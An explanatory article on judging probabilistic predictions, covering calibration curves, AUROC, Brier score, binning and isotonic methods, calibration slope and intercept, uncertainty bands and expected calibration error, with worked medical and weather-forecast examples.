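# Calibration curves and AUROC: how to judge probabilistic predictions, overall and across demographic groups

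## What do calibration and AUROC each measure?

A probabilistic classifier is a model that takes facts about a case and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the chance that a certain event has happened or will happen. For example, it might estimate the chance that a patient's ovarian tumour is malignant, that an email is spam, or that it will rain on a given day. This number is called a predicted probability, or score. An ordinary classifier returns only a yes or a no, whereas a score lets someone who knows the consequences of a wrong yes and a wrong no make that decision.

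Scores can be good in two ways, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other. Calibration is how closely the scores match how often the event happens. If a forecast is well calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Discrimination is how well the scores rank cases with the event above cases without it, regardless of their exact values. Calibration is usually plotted as a calibration curve, and the usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve.

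### Why nobody can check a single 0.7

Suppose a model gives a patient who is leaving hospital a 0.7 chance of returning within a month. Whether or not the patient returns, that one outcome can't refute the prediction, because a 0.7 chance allows for both. A single outcome can refute a prediction only if the prediction was exactly 0 or 1.

We can check predictions as a group. If 1,000 patients all received a predicted probability of 0.7, we can count how many returned. The prediction was right for that group if close to 700 returned, and badly wrong if only 500 did.

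That still doesn't make 0.7 the true risk of any one patient. *On Individual Risk* (2014) examines ways to derive one person's risk from group frequencies and concludes that none is entirely satisfactory. Reasoning in the other direction, from individual risks to group frequencies, leads to essentially unique values, but those values are relative to a particular body of information, and typically nobody can compute them. So it is sensible to read 0.7 as the patient's risk given the information this model uses. Another model that also uses blood tests may give the same patient 0.4, and both may be perfectly calibrated.

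The definition of calibration therefore concerns collections. Write Y for the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not) and S for the score. A model is calibrated if

P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s

for every value s that the model gives out. In words: among the cases with score s, a share s turn out positive. A calibration curve, or reliability diagram, plots the observed frequency against the predicted probability, and a calibrated model lies on the diagonal. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, call this "moderate" calibration. Their "strong" calibration would need the predicted risk to be right for every possible combination of the facts that go into the model, which they regard as a utopian goal.

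### Six patients and eight pairs

Here is a toy set of six patients, small enough to work through by hand.

| Patient | Score | Returned within a month? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | yes |
| B | 0.50 | no |
| C | 0.25 | yes |
| D | 0.25 | no |
| E | 0.25 | no |
| F | 0.25 | no |

The base rate, meaning the share of positive cases, is 2 in 6. The scores are exactly calibrated: of the two patients at 0.50 one returned, and of the four at 0.25 one returned. (Six patients are far too few to test a real model. The match is exact because the example is built that way.)

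AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counted as half. Here, pairing each of the 2 patients who returned with each of the 4 who did not gives 8 pairs. A pair counts as 1 if the patient who returned has the higher score, ½ if the scores are equal, and 0 otherwise. Patient A scores higher than D, E and F and the same as B, which gives 3½ points. Patient C scores the same as D, E and F and lower than B, which gives 1½. The AUROC is therefore 5/8, or 0.625. A model with no ability to discriminate has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that discriminates perfectly has an AUROC of 1.

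The curve in the name plots the hit rate on the vertical axis against the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis, with one point for each threshold. Patients are flagged if their score reaches the threshold. The hit rate is the share of returning patients who are flagged, and the false alarm rate is the share of non-returning patients who are flagged. In the toy set, a threshold above 0.50 flags nobody and gives the point (0, 0). A threshold of 0.50 flags A and B, for a hit rate of ½ and a false alarm rate of ¼. A threshold of 0.25 flags everybody and gives (1, 1). The area under the straight lines joining these three points is 1/16 + 9/16, which is again 0.625.

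Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained to radiologists that the area under the curve, the chance of ranking a random pair correctly and the Wilcoxon statistic (an older tool for testing whether one population tends to have higher values than another) are all the same quantity. In their example, a single reader rated 109 CT images, 58 normal and 51 abnormal, on a five-step scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". There were 2,958 pairs of one normal and one abnormal image, and the area was 0.893. The ratings were enough to calculate the AUROC, which depends only on their order, but checking calibration would require assigning probabilities to ratings such as "probably abnormal".

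### Doubling every score

Doubling all six scores gives A and B 1.00 and the others 0.50. The ranking doesn't change, so the AUROC is still 0.625. But the scores are no longer calibrated. They are too high, since only half of the patients at 1.00 returned and a quarter of those at 0.50. Halving the original scores also leaves the AUROC at 0.625 but makes the scores too low, since half of the patients at 0.25 returned and a quarter of those at 0.125.

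Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* that any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves the ROC curve unchanged, because it keeps the scores in the same order. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, using ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the AUROC, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then be advised against advanced surgery.

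ADNEX's actual probabilities were also too low in a test on 894 women, though by much less than if they had been divided by 100. There were 23% more malignant tumours than the probabilities added up to, even though the AUROC was high, at 0.91.

Miscalibration of this kind can matter much more than a small difference in AUROC. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) compare two British models of the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, which other researchers had tested on 2 million patients. QRISK2-2011 had an AUROC of 0.771 and was well calibrated. NICE Framingham had a very slightly higher AUROC, 0.776, but overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while NICE Framingham would select 206, nearly twice as many.

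A model can also be well calibrated but unable to rank patients. If it gives all six patients the base rate of 1/3, its scores are perfectly calibrated, because a third of the patients who received that score did return. But every pair is tied, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the scores don't help in deciding whom to call first.

Base rates also affect the two properties differently. A second hospital might have one patient like A and one like C, as in the toy set, but ten like each of B, D, E and F. The AUROC would still be 0.625, because it depends on how the scores of returning and non-returning patients compare, not on how many patients are in each group. But the predictions would be badly calibrated, since only 1 in 11 of the patients at 0.50 would return, and 1 in 31 of those at 0.25.

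### Accuracy and the Brier score

Accuracy is the share of cases that a model classifies correctly at a given threshold. If we flag every patient in the toy set with a score of 0.4 or more, the model is right about A, D, E and F and wrong about B and C, so its accuracy is 4 in 6. Flagging nobody would be just as accurate. If only 1% of patients returned, flagging nobody would be 99% accurate.

Accuracy depends on the threshold and the base rate, while AUROC doesn't use a threshold. Accuracy also ignores how far a score is from the threshold, so 0.41 and 0.99 count the same if they are on the same side of it. Accuracy can even fall when the probabilities improve. When Van Calster and colleagues adjusted ADNEX to fit the test patients, its calibration curve moved closer to the diagonal, and its AUROC could not change because the women stayed in the same order of risk. Yet accuracy at the recommended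 threshold of 10% fell from 0.79. The original risks had been too low, so raising them put more women above the threshold, some with malignant tumours and some with benign ones. Doctors use such a low threshold because they accept up to nine unnecessary operations for each cancer they treat properly, and accuracy doesn't account for that trade-off.

"Accuracy" can refer to either AUROC or calibration. Hanley and McNeil use the word for the AUROC of diagnostic techniques, while Van Calster and colleagues (2019) use "accuracy of risk estimates" for calibration.

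The Brier score looks at the numbers directly. It is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and 0 would take a model that gave 1 to every positive case and 0 to every negative one. If an event has a true probability p and the forecast is s, the expected score is

(s − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster has no control over the second term, and the first is smallest when s = p. Forecasters therefore get the best score on average by stating the probability they believe, and statisticians call such a score proper. A model that gives everyone the base rate has a Brier score equal to the base rate times one minus the base rate, which is 0.25 when half of the cases are positive and 0.09 when a tenth are. A Brier score of 0.1 may thus be excellent in the first population, but in the second it is worse than the score from giving everyone the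 base rate.

The table shows all of these measures for the six patients.

| Scores | AUROC | Calibrated? | Accuracy at 0.4 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (0.25 and 0.50) | 0.625 | yes | 4/6 | 0.208 |
| Doubled (0.50 and 1.00) | 0.625 | no | 2/6 | 0.333 |
| Halved (0.125 and 0.25) | 0.625 | no | 4/6 | 0.240 |
| Base rate for everyone (0.333) | 0.5 | yes | 4/6 | 0.222 |

The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination, and statisticians can split it into a part for each. Here the doubled and halved scores both do worse on it than predicting the base rate for every patient, even though they rank the patients better.

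### Where the curves came from

Calibration curves come from weather forecasting. Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, where some forecasters tried to get better grades instead of forecasting the weather they expected. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed his score to fix this. (His version adds up the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is double the modern score.) The paper also has a table that amounts to a calibration curve. It groups 85 forecasts of rain into five bands of probability and gives the observed frequency of rain in each band. The frequencies ran from 0.07 to 0.50, so even in the band from 0.80 to 1.00 it rained no more than half of the time. Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale. He added that matching probabilities to observed frequencies would not be enough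 to make forecasts useful, since the most useful ones are near 0 or 1.

By the 1970s forecasters were better calibrated. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) found that forecasters in American programmes could give reliable probabilities for rain and for maximum and minimum temperatures. Meteorologists used "reliable" to mean calibrated, which is why calibration curves are also called "reliability diagrams".

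Radar engineers developed the ROC curve during the Second World War, which explains the "receiver" in its name. Psychologists later used it to study perception, and it was already popular in radiology by the time of Hanley and McNeil's paper. *The Use of the Area Under the ROC Curve* (Bradley, 1997) investigated the area as a performance measure for machine learning.

These fields have been slower to adopt calibration. According to the 2019 paper by Van Calster and colleagues, systematic reviews of medical prediction models found that researchers assess calibration far less often than discrimination. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models for cardiac surgery, describes calibration as the measure that machine-learning studies in medicine most often omit. The 2024 guidance from Van Calster and colleagues lists both the AUROC and a calibration plot as essential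 to report.

### Two meanings of "group prediction"

Both measures appear in work on demographic groups, where the phrase "group prediction" can mean two things.

Some models predict the demographic group itself. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), for example, uses a person's surname and place of residence to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial or ethnic group. If its scores are calibrated, 70% of people with a score of 0.7 for a given group belong to that group. The AUROC measures how well the scores rank members of the group above non-members.

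Or it can mean that the group is a way of dividing people about whom a model predicts something else. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* is a study of this kind. The model, MUST-Plus, predicts malnutrition among patients of the Mount Sinai Health System, and the researchers examined its calibration in various subgroups of patients. The event is malnutrition throughout. Write G for the group, and the condition becomes

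P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s

for every score s and every group g. This is group calibration, and it asks more than calibration in the whole population, where a risk that is too high in one group can cancel one that is too low in another. An AUROC for each group, meanwhile, compares positive and negative cases within that group only. It leaves out every pair that takes its positive case from one group and its negative case from another.

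## How is a calibration curve drawn, and how is it read?

The six patients in the toy set had only two different scores, so two counts were enough to check their calibration. Most models, however, give almost every case a different score. If only one patient has a score of 0.412, the observed frequency at 0.412 is either 0 or 1, depending on whether that patient returned. A plot of such frequencies would show two rows of dots, one at 0 and one at 1, instead of a curve. As *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out, comparing scores with frequencies is then the same as comparing them with individual outcomes. Drawing a curve requires pooling cases with similar scores, and methods differ in how they pool them.

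### Cutting the scores into bins

The traditional method has five steps:

1. Sort the cases by score.
2. Cut them into bins, for example 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on.
3. In each bin, work out the mean score and the share of positive cases.
4. Plot one point per bin, with the mean score on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis.
5. Underneath, add a histogram showing how many cases are in each bin.

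*A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces an early example of the counting, Hallenbeck's 1920 table of 123 rain forecasts.

| Forecast chance of rain | Forecasts | Times it rained | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–19% | 22 | 4 | 18% |
| 20–29% | 31 | 7 | 23% |
| 30–39% | 18 | 6 | 33% |
| 40–49% | 15 | 8 | 53% |
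| 50–59% | 13 | 8 | 62% |
| 60–69% | 15 | 11 | 73% |
| 70–79% | 7 | 6 | 86% |
| 80–89% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The low forecasts were about right. From 40% upwards it rained more often than forecast, so these points lie above the diagonal. The forecasts in Brier's table erred the other way, and in the top band it rained far less often than forecast. The second column gives the histogram's counts, which show how many forecasts each row rests on. The apparent worst miss, in the 80–89% row, rests on a single forecast, as does the row below it.

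Some diagrams place each point at the midpoint of its bin instead of at the mean score, which can shift the point by up to half the bin's width. Silva Filho and colleagues show how misleading this can be, using only two bins, with midpoints 0.25 and 0.75. A model that gives 0 to a negative case and 1 to a positive case is perfect, but the midpoints put both of its points well off the diagonal. Another model gives 0 to four cases, one of them positive, and 1 to four others, three of them positive. It is badly calibrated, but the midpoints put both of its points exactly on the diagonal.

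### How the choice of bins changes the picture

Bins can have equal widths, like Hallenbeck's, or equal counts, which are common in medicine. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support*, which deals with hospital readmission, uses the usual method of sorting patients into ten equal-sized groups by predicted probability and plotting one point per group.

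Hallenbeck's table is small enough to try both on. Only the ranges of the forecasts survive, so the calculation here treats every forecast in the 20s as 25%, and so on, as Silva Filho and colleagues do. With just two bins of equal width, the forecasts below 50% average 28%, and it rained after 29% of them. That looks like excellent calibration, but the miss in the 40s no longer shows because 71 of the 86 forecasts in the bin were lower and close to right.

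Bins with roughly equal counts would be 10–19%, 20–29%, 30–49% and 50% or more, with 22, 31, 33 and 37 forecasts. Each bin then has enough forecasts that no point depends heavily on one day's outcome. But a single point represents the entire upper half of the scale, with a mean forecast of 65% and an observed frequency of 73%.

This is a practical problem wherever most scores are low. *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026) handles it by counting forecasts in 101 very narrow bins, then merging these into bins with roughly equal counts, each at most 0.1 wide. Without that limit, the few high probabilities would all end up in one misleadingly broad bin.

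Even a small change in the number of bins can change the shape of a calibration curve. In their 2020 paper on reliability diagrams, Dimitriadis and colleagues plot 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 bins of equal width. The three diagrams look drastically different, and the one with 10 bins has a sharp spike at about 0.25, caused by a bin with few forecasts. An analyst could have tried all three and reported only the one that made the forecasts look best calibrated.

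The number of bins should grow with the number of cases, because a fixed number of bins leaves some error however much data there is. Suppose n cases are split into m bins of equal count. Each bin has n/m cases, so the variance of its observed frequency is proportional to m/n, and too many bins make the curve noisy. Each bin also averages over a stretch of the true curve, which adds a squared error proportional to 1/m², so detail is lost if there are too few bins. The total error is smallest when m grows as the cube root of n. Going from 1,000 cases to a million should therefore multiply the number of bins by ten.

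### Letting the data choose the bins

Dimitriadis and colleagues propose CORP, a method that requires no choices from the analyst. (The name stands for "consistent, optimally binned, reproducible and PAV-based"; PAV is the algorithm described below.) CORP assumes only that the true frequency of the event never falls as the score rises. It picks the curve that has the smallest sum of squared differences from the outcomes without ever falling. Statisticians call this isotonic regression, and it can also be used to correct miscalibrated scores.

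The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm (PAV) finds the curve. Take five cases, sorted by score:

| Score | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted value | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Each case starts as its own block, with its outcome as the block's value. The algorithm scans from left to right for a block with a lower value than the one before it.

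- From 0.1 to 0.3 the value rises from 0 to 1, which is allowed.
- From 0.3 to 0.4 it falls from 1 to 0, which is a violation. The algorithm pools the two cases into one block and gives it their average, 0.5.
- The new block is still higher than the 0 before it, so nothing further back needs to change.
- The next value is 1, which is above 0.5, and the last is 1 again. Equal values are allowed, so the algorithm stops.

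The pooled value can be checked by finding the fitted values a and b for the two middle cases that minimize (a − 1)² + b², with a no greater than b. The unrestricted minimum, a = 1 and b = 0, breaks that restriction, so the best fit sets a and b equal, and the best common value is ½.

One merger can lead to another. If the case at 0.6 had been negative, its value of 0 would have been below the new block's 0.5, so the algorithm would have pooled all three cases at 1/3.

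The curve plots each fitted value against its original score, with straight lines joining the points. Here it is flat at 0.5 between the scores of 0.3 and 0.4, and at 1 between 0.6 and 0.8. Each flat stretch is a bin, and its height is the observed frequency in that bin. Unlike in ordinary binning, the outcomes determine where the bins begin and end.

In the Niamey data, for example, one set of forecasts came from the 52-member ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, so the probabilities were multiples of 1/52. The CORP curve is flat at 0.125 for forecasts from 9/52 to 20/52, and at 0.481 for those from 21/52 to 42/52. It therefore rained about half the time whether the forecast was 41% or 80%. Long flat stretches like these are a sign of weak discrimination, since the forecasts within them don't separate wet days from dry ones.

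In simulations, CORP had smaller errors than every binning rule that Dimitriadis and colleagues tried, at all sample sizes. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) also recommends isotonic regression as a stable alternative to bins. However, CORP assumes that the event never becomes less frequent as the predicted probability rises. If cases at 0.6 have the event less often than cases at 0.4, the curve can't dip. It shows a long flat stretch instead, which a reader could easily mistake for a lack of discrimination.

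### Smoothed curves in medicine

Medical statisticians usually prefer to draw a smooth curve, most often with a method called loess. To find the height of the curve at a predicted risk of 20%, loess fits a simple regression to the patients with predicted risks near 20%, giving the nearest ones the most weight. It repeats this along the whole axis. Splines, which are polynomial pieces joined end to end, are another option.

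Many plots show both a smooth curve and points for groups of patients. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, a guide to testing models on new patients, has an example plot for death within 30 days of a heart attack, with a smooth curve and ten circles, each for a group of patients. The curve uses every patient individually, so moving a boundary between groups doesn't change it. But the analyst still has to choose how wide a range of predicted risks to smooth over, and a narrower range gives a wigglier curve.

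Smoothing also needs enough patients. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) cite a suggested minimum of 200 with the event and 200 without, and add that the right number probably depends on how common the event is. For smaller samples, they consider it defensible to report only the calibration intercept and slope, two summary numbers described below.

In practice, papers often omit the plot. *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients*, a review of scores that hospitals use to spot patients who are getting worse, found that only 18% of articles testing a score on new patients reported calibration, and only four articles (5%) included a calibration plot.

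### Reading the shape

Where the curve is below the diagonal, the event happens less often than predicted, so the model overestimates risk. Where the curve is above the diagonal, the model underestimates risk. For example, the curve for the ovarian tumour model ADNEX in the 2024 guidance by Van Calster and colleagues is above the diagonal almost everywhere.

Other curves cross the diagonal. If the curve is flatter than the diagonal, low scores are too low and high scores are too high. The model is overconfident, because its scores are too close to 0 and 1. If the curve is steeper, low scores are too high and high scores are too low. The model is underconfident, because its scores are too close to the middle.

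Most people read these plots vertically and see points that are too high or too low. Silva Filho and colleagues suggest reading them horizontally as well, since the outcomes are fixed and only the scores can change. On a steep curve, the points at the lower left are too far right and those at the upper right are too far left, so the scores need to spread out.

"Overconfident" and "underconfident" are also used in another way. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) tests AI models that answer questions and give a confidence score for each answer, and it calls any point above the diagonal underconfident. This makes sense because the event is always "the answer is correct", so a score that is too low means too little confidence. It would not make sense for a disease. If a model gives a 2% risk to patients whose actual risk is 10%, the point is above the diagonal,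 but the model's confidence that they are healthy is too high (98% instead of 90%).

### The calibration intercept and slope

Two numbers can summarise these shapes. They come from a logistic regression of the outcomes on the scores:

logit(p) = α + β · logit(s), where logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s))

Here s is the score and p is the fitted frequency of the event. The ratio s / (1 − s) is the odds, so a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. In terms of odds, the formula raises s / (1 − s) to the power β and multiplies the result by e^α. A calibrated model has α = 0 and β = 1, which leaves every score unchanged. β is called the calibration slope. *External validation, update and development of prediction models for pre-eclampsia*, a plan for testing models of a dangerous complication of pregnancy, uses the same formula and treats a slope below 1 as a sign of overfitting, meaning that a model has learned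 chance patterns in its original data.

The following table shows what the formula gives for four simple curves.

| Shape of curve | α | β | Frequency at score 0.1 | At 0.5 | At 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the diagonal | −1 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| Above the diagonal | 1 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Too flat | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Too steep | 0 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

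The last two curves cross the diagonal at 0.5 only because α is 0. When the event is rare, the curve of a model that is right on average but overconfident would cross the diagonal at a much lower score.

The calibration intercept that medical papers report is usually not the α estimated alongside the slope. To get it, researchers fit the formula again with β fixed at 1, so that the intercept shows only whether the scores as a whole are too low (a positive intercept) or too high (a negative one). Van Calster and colleagues describe the intercept as a measure of height and the slope as a measure of width.

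ADNEX had a slope of 0.93, so the spread of its scores was about right, but its intercept was 0.81, so the scores were too low. With that intercept, the actual odds are e^0.81, or about 2.2, times the predicted odds. A predicted risk of 10%, the recommended threshold, would therefore correspond to an actual risk of about 20%.

Van Calster and colleagues (2019) describe a model for coronary artery disease that other researchers built on 5,677 patients and then tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. The intercept was −1.04, so the predicted risks were too high overall, and the slope was 0.63, so they were also too extreme. The model overstated risk even though the disease was more common in Innsbruck (44% of patients) than among the patients it was built on (31%).

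The slope alone does not establish calibration. The first two rows of the table both have a slope of exactly 1 but are badly calibrated. Yet Stevens and Poppe (2020, *Use and misuse of the calibration slope*) found that 17 of 33 papers testing prediction models used the slope as their only measure of calibration.

Adding the intercept helps, but an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 still don't guarantee a good curve. The formula can only describe smooth curves of a few shapes, and a real curve may lie above the diagonal in some places and below it in others, so that the deviations average out. *Analysis of endometrial histopathological classifications and associated factors in infertile women* reports a recent model that predicts abnormalities in the lining of the womb, with an intercept of 0.168 and a slope of 0.810. Those numbers suggest that the predicted risks are slightly too low and somewhat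 too extreme. The curve itself fell on both sides of the diagonal, with wide uncertainty in the middle and at the top.

### Could the gap be chance?

Even a perfectly calibrated model's curve won't lie exactly on the diagonal, because outcomes vary by chance. Analysts therefore add one of two kinds of band to the plot.

A consistency band surrounds the diagonal and shows how far the estimated curve could fall from it by chance if the model were calibrated. A confidence band surrounds the estimated curve and shows which true curves are compatible with the data.

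In the 40–49% row of Hallenbeck's table, it rained after 8 of 15 forecasts. A consistency check assumes that the true chance of rain was 45%. Rain would then follow 6.75 of 15 such forecasts on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.9, so 8 is an ordinary result. A confidence interval instead starts from the 8 in 15 and gives the range of true chances that could plausibly have led to it. The standard 95% interval runs from 27% to 79%, which includes 45%. By either method, this row alone is no evidence of miscalibration.

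Intervals like this one, calculated separately for each bin, are the simplest to add to a plot. But Silva Filho and colleagues warn that these intervals treat the bins and their mean scores as fixed, although both would differ in another sample. Resampling avoids this problem. To make a consistency band, a computer repeatedly resamples the real scores, simulates an outcome for each case by treating its score as the true probability, and redraws the curve. The band contains the middle 90% of the curves' heights at each score. To make a confidence band, the CORP method uses the fitted values as the true probabilities instead.

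In their 2023 paper, Dimitriadis and colleagues use consistency bands by default, because the usual question is whether a gap could be due to chance alone. They apply the bands to four sets of solar flare forecasts. The curves for the American and South Korean agencies stayed mostly within the bands. The curves for the Royal Observatory of Belgium and Trinity College Dublin fell well below the diagonal, so both had forecast too many flares.

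A confidence band that is right at each score separately can still miss part of the true curve. Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues (2022), in *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions*, construct a band that covers the whole curve at once, assuming only that the curve never falls. Their method looks at every run of cases with neighbouring scores. Since the curve never falls, the true frequency at the left end of a run can't exceed the run's average, and the true frequency at the right end can't be below it. The number of positive cases in the run limits how high or low that average could be. Each run therefore gives an upper limit for its left end and everything further left, and a lower limit for its right end and everything further right. The method widens each limit enough that all of them can hold together, then uses the tightest ones at each score to form the band.

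However, the band is too wide to be useful with fewer than 5,000 cases. It is narrowest where the event is very rare or very common, which suits many medical uses.

Such a band can also support the conclusion that a model is calibrated to within a stated margin, which the traditional Hosmer–Lemeshow test can't do. The test sorts cases into bins and checks whether the gaps between predicted and observed rates are larger than chance would produce. A model may therefore pass only because the sample is small, or fail over a trivial gap because the sample is very large. In an example on low birth weight, the test strongly rejected calibration, but the band contained the whole diagonal and showed that the model was very accurate for the low risks that mattered most. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) advise against using the test at all.

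### More than two classes

Some models, such as BISG, give a probability to each of several classes. The usual approach is to draw one curve per class. To draw the curve for class 1, treat class 1 as the event and everything else as its absence, and proceed as before. Then do the same for class 2, and so on. (With only two classes the second curve is just the first turned upside down and back to front, so one is enough.)

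Silva Filho and colleagues work through a toy example with 30 cases and three classes. Seven cases have class 1 scores between 0.6 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.77, but only two of them belong to class 1. Four cases have class 3 scores in the same range, with a mean of 0.72, and three of them belong to class 3. A score of about 0.75 is therefore far too high for class 1 and about right for class 3. No case has a class 2 score above 0.6, so the class 2 curve has no points in that range.

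Splitting the data by class can leave little evidence about rare classes. *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) has a separate diagram for each class, based on 310 cases in all, and uses loess curves and bins that adapt to the data.

Machine-learning papers often show a single confidence curve instead of one curve per class. It uses only the highest probability the model gives each case and shows how often that top choice is right. A model can be well calibrated on the per-class curves but not on the confidence curve, or the reverse. Silva Filho and colleagues construct a set of 40 cases in which the curves for all three classes lie exactly on the diagonal. In 20 of these cases the model's highest probability is 0.4, but its top choice is right in only 7 of them, or 35%.

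### The forecaster who always gives the base rate

A calibration curve describes groups of cases rather than individual ones. As *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones* points out, a calibrated model may give the same probabilities to an easy sample and a hard one, and the curve doesn't distinguish them.

The curve also doesn't show whether the scores are informative, as in the toy set when every patient received the base rate. In Hallenbeck's table, it rained after 52 of the 123 forecasts, a base rate of 42%. If a rival had known this figure in advance and forecast it every time, the rival's calibration curve would be a single point exactly on the diagonal. The rival would be better calibrated than Hallenbeck, whose forecasts were about 8 percentage points too low in several bins. But the rival's forecasts would be useless for telling which days were more likely to have rain, because they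 would be the same every day.

The rival does worse on other measures. If we take the middle of each range as the forecast, the real forecasts have an AUROC of 0.76 and a Brier score of 0.193, compared with 0.5 and 0.244 for the rival.

Gneiting and Resin (2022), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, show the same contrast with real predictions of the size of a butterfly population. Because these predictions are quantities rather than probabilities, calibration here means that the average outcome matches the prediction. A model with no explanatory variables and a regression model were both well calibrated, but the regression was far better at telling large populations from small ones. The histogram under a calibration curve can give a first sign that calibrated predictions separate cases poorly. If a forecaster always gives the base rate, the histogram has only one bar.

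## Can the curve be reduced to one number, and can groups be compared by it?

Anyone comparing twenty models, or one model across forty groups of people, will struggle to do it by looking at the curves. Most researchers reduce each curve to a single number, usually the expected calibration error (ECE). This is the average gap between the binned curve and the diagonal, weighted by bin size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |o_b − s_b|

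Here n is the number of cases, n_b is the number in bin b, o_b is the share of cases in that bin that are positive, and s_b is the mean score of all cases in the bin.

In the 40–49% row of Hallenbeck's rain table, which Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce, the gap is about 8 percentage points. The row has 15 of the 123 forecasts, so it adds about 0.01 to the ECE. All nine rows together give 0.049, an average miss of about 5 points. But other bins give other answers for the same forecasts:

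| Bins | ECE |
|---|---|
| One bin, or two of equal width | 0.032 |
| Four with roughly equal counts | 0.044 |
| Hallenbeck's nine rows | 0.049 |
| One bin per forecast | 0.392 |

Merging two bins never raises the ECE, and it lowers the ECE if the scores were too high in one bin and too low in the other, because the errors then cancel. According to *An Operational Perspective to Fairness Interventions* (2023), the ECE underestimates the true error because it uses a fixed number of bins.

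The last row of the table shows the opposite problem. With one forecast per bin, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 40% forecasts would each appear to be off by 40 or 60 points.

### Chance alone produces an error

Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated, its scores are all near 0.5, and each bin holds m people. The observed frequency in a bin then varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / m), or 0.5/√m. For a roughly normal distribution, the average absolute deviation is about 0.8 times the standard deviation (the exact factor is √(2/π)). The expected gap between the observed frequency and the average score is therefore about 0.4/√m, which is 0.09 with 20 people per bin and 0.009 with 2,000.

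Adding more bins of the same size doesn't help. Some observed frequencies will be too high and others too low, but the ECE counts both as error, so they don't cancel.

Even if Hallenbeck's forecasts had been perfectly calibrated, chance would have given an average ECE of about 0.09 with his nine rows. His actual ECE was only 0.049, so it is not evidence of miscalibration.

The bias is much smaller when a model is badly calibrated. If the true gap is 0.2, chance will sometimes widen or narrow it but rarely reverse it, so even 20 people per bin give an average very close to 0.2. *The Confidence Trap* (2026), a study of gender bias in language models, reports mean ECE for random subsets of a 771-item test set. The mean was 0.263 with 50 items and 0.240 with 500, so most of the error was real miscalibration, and the smaller samples added only about 0.02.

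More data removes the bias only if the number of cases in each bin also grows. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, prove that binned errors reach a "noise floor" if the bins keep getting narrower while the number of cases in each stays limited. Choosing the bins better also reduces the bias. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) compared seven estimators on simulated data, where the true error was known. The least biased estimator put equal numbers of cases in each bin and used as many bins as possible without the curve ever falling.

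### Alternatives to bins

*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) counts 82 major measures. The four below all avoid bins, and each has its own limitation.

**The integrated calibration index (ICI)** is the average, across patients, of the distance between the predicted risk and the height of a smoothed calibration curve at that risk. *Graphical calibration curves and the integrated calibration index (ICI)* also describes E50 and E90, the median and the 90th percentile of the same distances. An E90 of 0.05 means that for a tenth of patients the distance is at least 5 percentage points. None of these numbers shows whether the predicted risks are too high or too low. They also depend on how heavily the analyst smooths the curve, because a less smooth curve deviates further from the diagonal by chance.

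**The Spiegelhalter Z statistic** compares the Brier score with the value it would have on average if every score were the true probability. With s for the score and y for the outcome,

Z = Σ (y − s)(1 − 2s) / √[Σ (1 − 2s)² s(1 − s)]

A Z value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is evidence of miscalibration at the usual 5% level. Manokhin (2026) uses Z to rank 21 classifiers in *The Manokhin Probability Matrix*, but acknowledges that it mainly tests whether the average prediction matches the overall event rate and can miss errors in the curve's shape.

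That description fits rare events, where nearly all scores are below 0.5 and the factor (1 − 2s) is positive. With scores on both sides of 0.5, Z can fail to detect even that the average score is wrong. Suppose half of the cases have a score of 0.3 and a true frequency of 0.4, and the other half have a score of 0.7 and a true frequency of 0.8. Every score is 10 percentage points too low, but the two halves' contributions to Z cancel, so Z averages 0.

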